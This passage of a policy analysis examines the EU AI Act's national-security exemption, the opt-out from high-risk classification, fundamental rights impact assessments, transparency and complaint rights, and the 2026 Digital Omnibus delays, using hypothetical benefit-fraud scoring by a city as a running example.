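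Judging by the documents, France was the exemption's most forceful known defender, but it did not invent the wording, which was already in Slovenia's draft, and many others also supported it. Maggiore and colleagues also overstate the exemption's effect when they write that police with national-security concerns could now freely target climate demonstrations with AI surveillance. Police who watch a demonstration to prevent crime or disorder are doing law enforcement, which the Act covers. The claim would be much more accurate about an intelligence service.

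### The Council of Europe's convention

Day and colleagues say the Act's final text also "tipped the scales" towards a similar exemption in the Council of Europe's convention on AI, the first international treaty on the subject. The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation with 46 member states and is separate from the EU.

Both sets of negotiators were considering the idea well before the Act was final. Korff criticised it in both negotiations in October 2022, when the convention was only a "zero draft". ECNL's *Potential loopholes in new European legislation* (August 2023) reported that it was still under consideration in both. The timing of a later change fits the claim better. According to Constantino and van der Linden, a convention draft of 18 December 2023, nine days after the deal on the Act, exempted only "essential" national-security interests. The final convention omits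 that qualifier.

The Act may well have helped to remove it. But many of the same governments were negotiating both texts, and Vogiatzoglou traces both exemptions to their wish for more freedom to act on security. They could have pressed for a broad exemption in the convention even if the Act had not contained one. Proving that the Act was decisive would require minutes from the convention talks like those that Investigate Europe obtained from the EU.

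The convention lets states exclude activities that protect their national security, on the understanding that they still respect international human-rights law. Article 2(3) of the AI Act has no such condition, although the same human-rights treaties bind EU governments anyway.

### Evidence of use and abuse

Prabu and Wisniak surveyed several European countries in February 2026 and named no government that had invoked Article 2(3) to avoid the Act. No such case seems to have become public since. The documented cases all concern something slightly different.

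The clearest example is BOSCO, a Spanish program that has helped decide since 2017 who gets vouchers for electricity bills. Civio, a civil-society organisation, asked for its source code in 2018. According to Prabu and Wisniak, the government refused on grounds of national security, and Spain's Supreme Court rejected that argument in 2025 and ordered the government to give access. The case is good evidence that governments stretch the concept of national security, and also evidence that courts can stop them. But the dispute was about access to information, it began before the Act existed, and BOSCO may not count as AI under the Act if it only applies fixed eligibility rules.

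Serbia's government gave a similar reason when the country's equality commissioner asked to see an algorithm used in social services. Prabu and Wisniak report no court victory there. Serbia is not in the EU, so the Act does not bind it.

Since 2015, French intelligence law has allowed algorithms to search large sets of communications metadata for signs of terrorism, and the authorities later extended the searches to websites and messaging apps. A 2024 law added an experimental algorithm to detect foreign interference. If these systems count as AI, Article 2(3) probably exempts them. Prabu and Wisniak describe the systems' scope and safeguards as opaque, which is a reason for concern but does not establish abuse. The limits in *La Quadrature du Net* still apply where the data come from phone and internet companies.

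The remaining claims are predictions. Hungary had not invoked national security for its face-recognition law when Prabu and Wisniak wrote, and France did not invoke it for the Olympic cameras. Prabu and Wisniak warn that governments could invoke it in future, and that Serbia might use face-recognition software it has bought for mass surveillance. Day and colleagues' examples, from France and Hungary, concern restrictions on protest, speech and association, and also predate the Act.

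The lack of cases is weak evidence that the exemption is harmless. Security programmes are often classified, and exempt systems do not appear in the Act's database or go through its impact assessment. Because the exemption is automatic, there may be no written decision for a journalist to request or a court to review. By contrast, Civio could ask for BOSCO's code because the vouchers were public knowledge.

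## Do the rules for high-risk systems protect the people affected?

Suppose a city buys software that scores everyone on housing benefit for risk of fraud, and inspectors investigate the people with the highest scores. Such tools have done serious harm. Day and colleagues link to Amnesty International's account of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority's risk model treated foreign nationality as a warning sign. The Act would protect the city's claimants better than the analysis suggests, mainly because the vendor could not opt out of the high-risk rules. But these rules start in December 2027 at the earliest, and may not apply to older software until August 2030.

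### Can the vendor opt out?

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes software that public authorities use to judge who qualifies for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. The list probably covers the city's tool, because a high score can lead to someone losing money. The vendor might reply that the tool only picks files for inspection and that a person decides everything else.

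Day and colleagues feared exactly this argument. Article 6(3), whose wording Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy shows unchanged, lets a provider declare a listed system not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The system must also meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
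- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment.

The vendor of a fraud score cannot use the last condition to opt out, even though the condition sounds a lot like a description of such a score. Under the final rule in Article 6(3), which the analysis does not mention, a listed system always counts as high-risk if it profiles people. The Act takes its definition of profiling from data-protection law, where it means using automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone's economic situation, reliability, behaviour or similar traits. A fraud score does this, so it counts as high-risk however small a part it plays in the final decision.

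That answers much of the objection. Software that assesses the risk posed by a visa applicant, one of Day and colleagues' examples, also profiles people. Providers can still opt out for tools that handle files without evaluating anyone, such as a program that translates asylum interviews or summarises a claimant's papers for a caseworker. Someone could lose their benefit because a summary left out a doctor's letter, yet the provider could reasonably argue that the software only does preparatory work.

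The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would narrow the opt-out further. Under the draft, a provider cannot exempt a system simply by requiring a human to be involved. Modules that together influence a decision count as one system, even if some would be exempt on their own. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, more than three months after the Act's deadline of 2 February, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December.

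Classification also depends on the purpose that the provider states. If the city turns a general data-analysis product into a fraud scorer, it becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act this summer, obliges the original vendor to help by handing over documentation and explaining known limitations. The vendor is exempt if it has clearly specified that its product must not be changed into a high-risk system. Cautious vendors will probably write that into every contract, and the city would then have to prove the safety of software it did not build.

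A provider can opt out without anyone's approval, but it must write down its assessment before selling the system, show it to national authorities on request and register the system in an EU database. If it wrongly concludes that its system profiles no one, it can keep selling it until an authority notices. The authority can then order the provider to comply, and can fine it if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules. Day and colleagues doubted that the new authorities would have the money and staff for this work. Early signs support them, since the Omnibus lists delays in setting up national authorities as one reason for postponing the rules.

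The Omnibus also made opt-outs harder for outsiders to check. It kept the duty to register but removed from the entry the provider's short summary of its reasons and the list of countries where the system is available. Outsiders will still see which of the four conditions a provider relies on, but not why it thinks the condition applies. If the system is for police or migration authorities, the entry is closed to the public and does not name the condition.

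### The impact assessment

The city must complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before first using its tool, because the tool is high-risk. Besides public bodies, Article 27 covers only a few kinds of private firm, such as banks that score credit, so a private employer that screens job applicants with AI does not have to do an assessment. Day and colleagues do not list this gap among the law's shortcomings and write as if the duty covered deployers in general, so the law is weaker here than they say.

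The city has to describe six things:

1. the process in which it will use the tool
2. how long and how often it will use it
3. which groups the tool is likely to affect
4. the specific harms those groups risk
5. how staff will oversee the tool
6. what the city will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain

It sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act, and must update them if the facts change.

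Day and colleagues object that nothing here requires the city to judge whether the harms are acceptable or to prevent them. They are right about Article 27. The city could meet all of the article's requirements by writing that the tool will probably flag migrants more often than other claimants and describing its complaints procedure.

Other rules partly fill the gap. Under Article 9, the provider must reduce risks to fundamental rights until the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable", although this covers only risks that better design or technical information can reasonably reduce. Under Article 26, a deployer must suspend a system if it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. EU product law defines such a risk as one that goes beyond what is reasonable and acceptable, so a city that predicted serious discrimination in its own assessment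 might have to stop using the tool. Data-protection law requires a separate assessment of whether processing people's data is necessary and proportionate. But none of these rules requires one overall decision, before the launch, that this city is justified in using this tool on these people. Day and colleagues also wanted public authorities to assess the effect on the rule of law, which Article 27 does not require.

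Their objection about consultation is also correct. A recital only suggests that deployers could involve affected groups, independent experts and civil society where appropriate. Data-protection law goes slightly further and requires organisations to seek the views of the people concerned, but again only where appropriate. The city could therefore complete the assessment without speaking to any claimants.

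The AI Office could fix some of this with a template for the assessments, as Day and colleagues hoped. The Omnibus still requires the Office to write one, to help deployers comply "in a simplified manner", and lets deployers reuse parts of their data-protection assessment. It is unclear whether the Office has published the template. A good one could include questions about whom the city consulted and whether it considers the harms acceptable, but it could not require the city to consult anyone or make that judgement, because Article 27 does not.

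### What the public can see

The city must register its use of the tool in the public part of the EU database, with summaries of its FRIA and its data-protection assessment. A claimant or a local newspaper could look them up.

A police force that buys a similar tool to predict which suspects will reoffend must do the same assessment, but its register entry goes into a closed section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. The entry does little more than identify the force and link to the provider's entry, which leaves out what data the system uses and how it works. The summary of the FRIA does not go into the register.

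Day and colleagues are therefore right that the public may never learn from the register that a police force uses such a system. The regulator should receive the assessment itself, but in a statement AlgorithmWatch published in 2024, a coalition pointed out an exemption for exceptional reasons of public security, which it said authorities often misuse.

Suspects could use technical details to evade a system, which justifies some secrecy, but that is a poor reason to hide the fact that a police force scores people at all. If police investigators used the city's software to profile benefit claimants in a criminal case, their use would belong in the closed section, even though the claimants would now risk a conviction as well as the loss of their benefits.

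The analysis overstates how much private companies must disclose. It says that deployers will "in principle" publish a summary of their assessments, but only public authorities and those acting for them have to register their use. A bank, for example, must assess its credit-scoring system but can keep the findings from the public.

### After a wrong score

If a city stops a woman's benefit after her score triggers an investigation, it must tell her that it uses a high-risk system to help make decisions about her. Under Article 86, she can also demand a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Day and colleagues do not distinguish this right from the right to complain when they say that authorities need not respond "to such requests". The city must explain and cannot ignore her request. But the right covers only high-risk systems, so a provider that opts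 out of the high-risk classification also removes the city's duty to explain.

Her right to complain is much weaker. The market surveillance authority must take her complaint into account and handle it under its own procedures, but the Act does not entitle her to a decision on her case. Data-protection law, by contrast, would let her go to court if the regulator left her complaint unanswered for three months.

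Under the Omnibus, if the company that made the fraud tool also developed the general-purpose model inside it, the AI Office supervises the company, while the national authority still supervises the city. The national authority can ask the Office to act, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will.

Day and colleagues point out that an organisation could file a complaint on behalf of people harmed by credit scoring, but not on behalf of protesters filmed by the police. This is because the Act has no general rule on representation. Instead, it adds itself to the laws covered by a 2020 directive that lets approved organisations take action against traders who harm consumers. That directive protects a bank's customers but not protesters. It also excludes the woman who lost her benefit, since the city was not selling her anything, so the gap affects more people than their example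 suggests.

Public-interest organisations have more scope to complain under the Act than the coalition statement implies by listing their ability to do so among the missing provisions. Article 85 lets "any natural or legal person" complain if they have grounds to believe that someone has broken the Act, even if they are not the victim. Liberties or ECNL could complain in its own name about face recognition at a march. Neither could complain on behalf of an individual marcher under the AI Act, but data-protection law lets people authorise a qualifying non-profit to complain for them, including against the police.

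Equality bodies and similar authorities can also obtain documents under Article 77. Since the Omnibus, they must request these documents through the market surveillance authority, which must get any that are missing from the provider or deployer without undue delay. They can still ask the city directly where other laws allow it. This access could matter most with the police, because an equality body might be able to read an assessment that the public cannot.

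Day and colleagues call the advisory forum civil society's only formal way to influence how the law works in general. The Commission appoints its members and must balance commercial and non-commercial interests. Five bodies have permanent seats: the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, its cybersecurity agency and three European standards organisations. The Fundamental Rights Agency's seat guarantees some of the expertise that Day and colleagues asked for. The forum gives advice and publishes an annual report, but it cannot overrule the Commission or help the woman with her case. It is unclear whether the forum has started work or which civil-society groups, if any, sit on it.

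### The Digital Omnibus

Almost none of these protections is available yet. The Omnibus postponed the main high-risk rules by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, for listed uses such as the city's tool, and by a year, to 2 August 2028, for AI in regulated products. The impact assessment is among the postponed duties. The right to an explanation was not postponed, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the article that classifies systems as high-risk does not apply until December 2027. Claimants probably cannot use the right before then.

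Parliament approved the Omnibus on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. A footnote in the regulation gives that date for Parliament's vote and 29 June for the Council's decision, and the text adopted by the European Parliament (2026) confirms the date of Parliament's vote. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated this October, must therefore be mistaken in saying that Parliament and the Council adopted the Omnibus on 29 May. The regulation is dated 8 July. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), it appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and was to enter into force three days later.

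The Omnibus also added bans on sexual deepfakes and AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which took effect on 2 December 2026. Companies may not supply AI whose purpose is to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, or to make child sexual abuse material. They also may not supply AI that foreseeably produces such material unless they have put reasonable safeguards in place. Users break the ban only if they set out to make the material.

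The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) says the changes will support companies and prevent legal uncertainty while keeping the Act's main provisions. Companies did face uncertainty, because technical standards for high-risk AI were late. According to European Parliament Research, the Commission requested the standards from Europe's standards bodies in May 2023. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management. A company that follows an official standard can presume it complies with the matching rules. Without one, it has to work out for itself what the law's general requirements mean in practice.

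Legislators could still have brought in the impact assessments earlier than the technical requirements. The city does not need an engineering standard to write down which claimants its tool might harm, or to publish a summary, though it does need information from the vendor and a working regulator to report to.

AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus*, which summarises a joint paper by nine organisations including ECNL, calls the changes a rollback of safeguards that had not yet begun to apply. It accepts that the new bans address severe harms, but objects to adding them through a supposedly technical law when the Act already had a procedure for reviewing its bans. It also criticises the rushed timetable and the lack of a proper impact assessment, and warns that powerful companies will treat the period before a law applies as a second chance to weaken it.

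By contrast, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act overregulates and requires too much of high-risk systems. She thinks the Omnibus made changes "more cosmetic than real" and mostly provided more time.

Raposo is closer to right about the content of the rules, at least for the city, whose duties in 2027 will be almost the same as those the 2024 text set for 2026. Her charge of overregulation is more plausible for providers, who must test and document their systems, than for a city that has to answer six questions about a tool that can cut off people's income. AlgorithmWatch has the better case on timing, because the sixteen-month delay disadvantages people whom authorities are already scoring.

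Some of the people affected will wait much longer for protection. Under Article 111, systems already on the market when the high-risk rules start do not have to comply unless their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, while other systems have no final deadline. By postponing the start, the Omnibus gave vendors sixteen more months to qualify their products for this exception. Under one of its recitals, the exception covers every unit of a model if the first unit was on the market in time. If a vendor sells its fraud tool to one city in November 2027, a second city can buy the same version in 2029 and score its claimants until August 2030 without doing an impact assessment.
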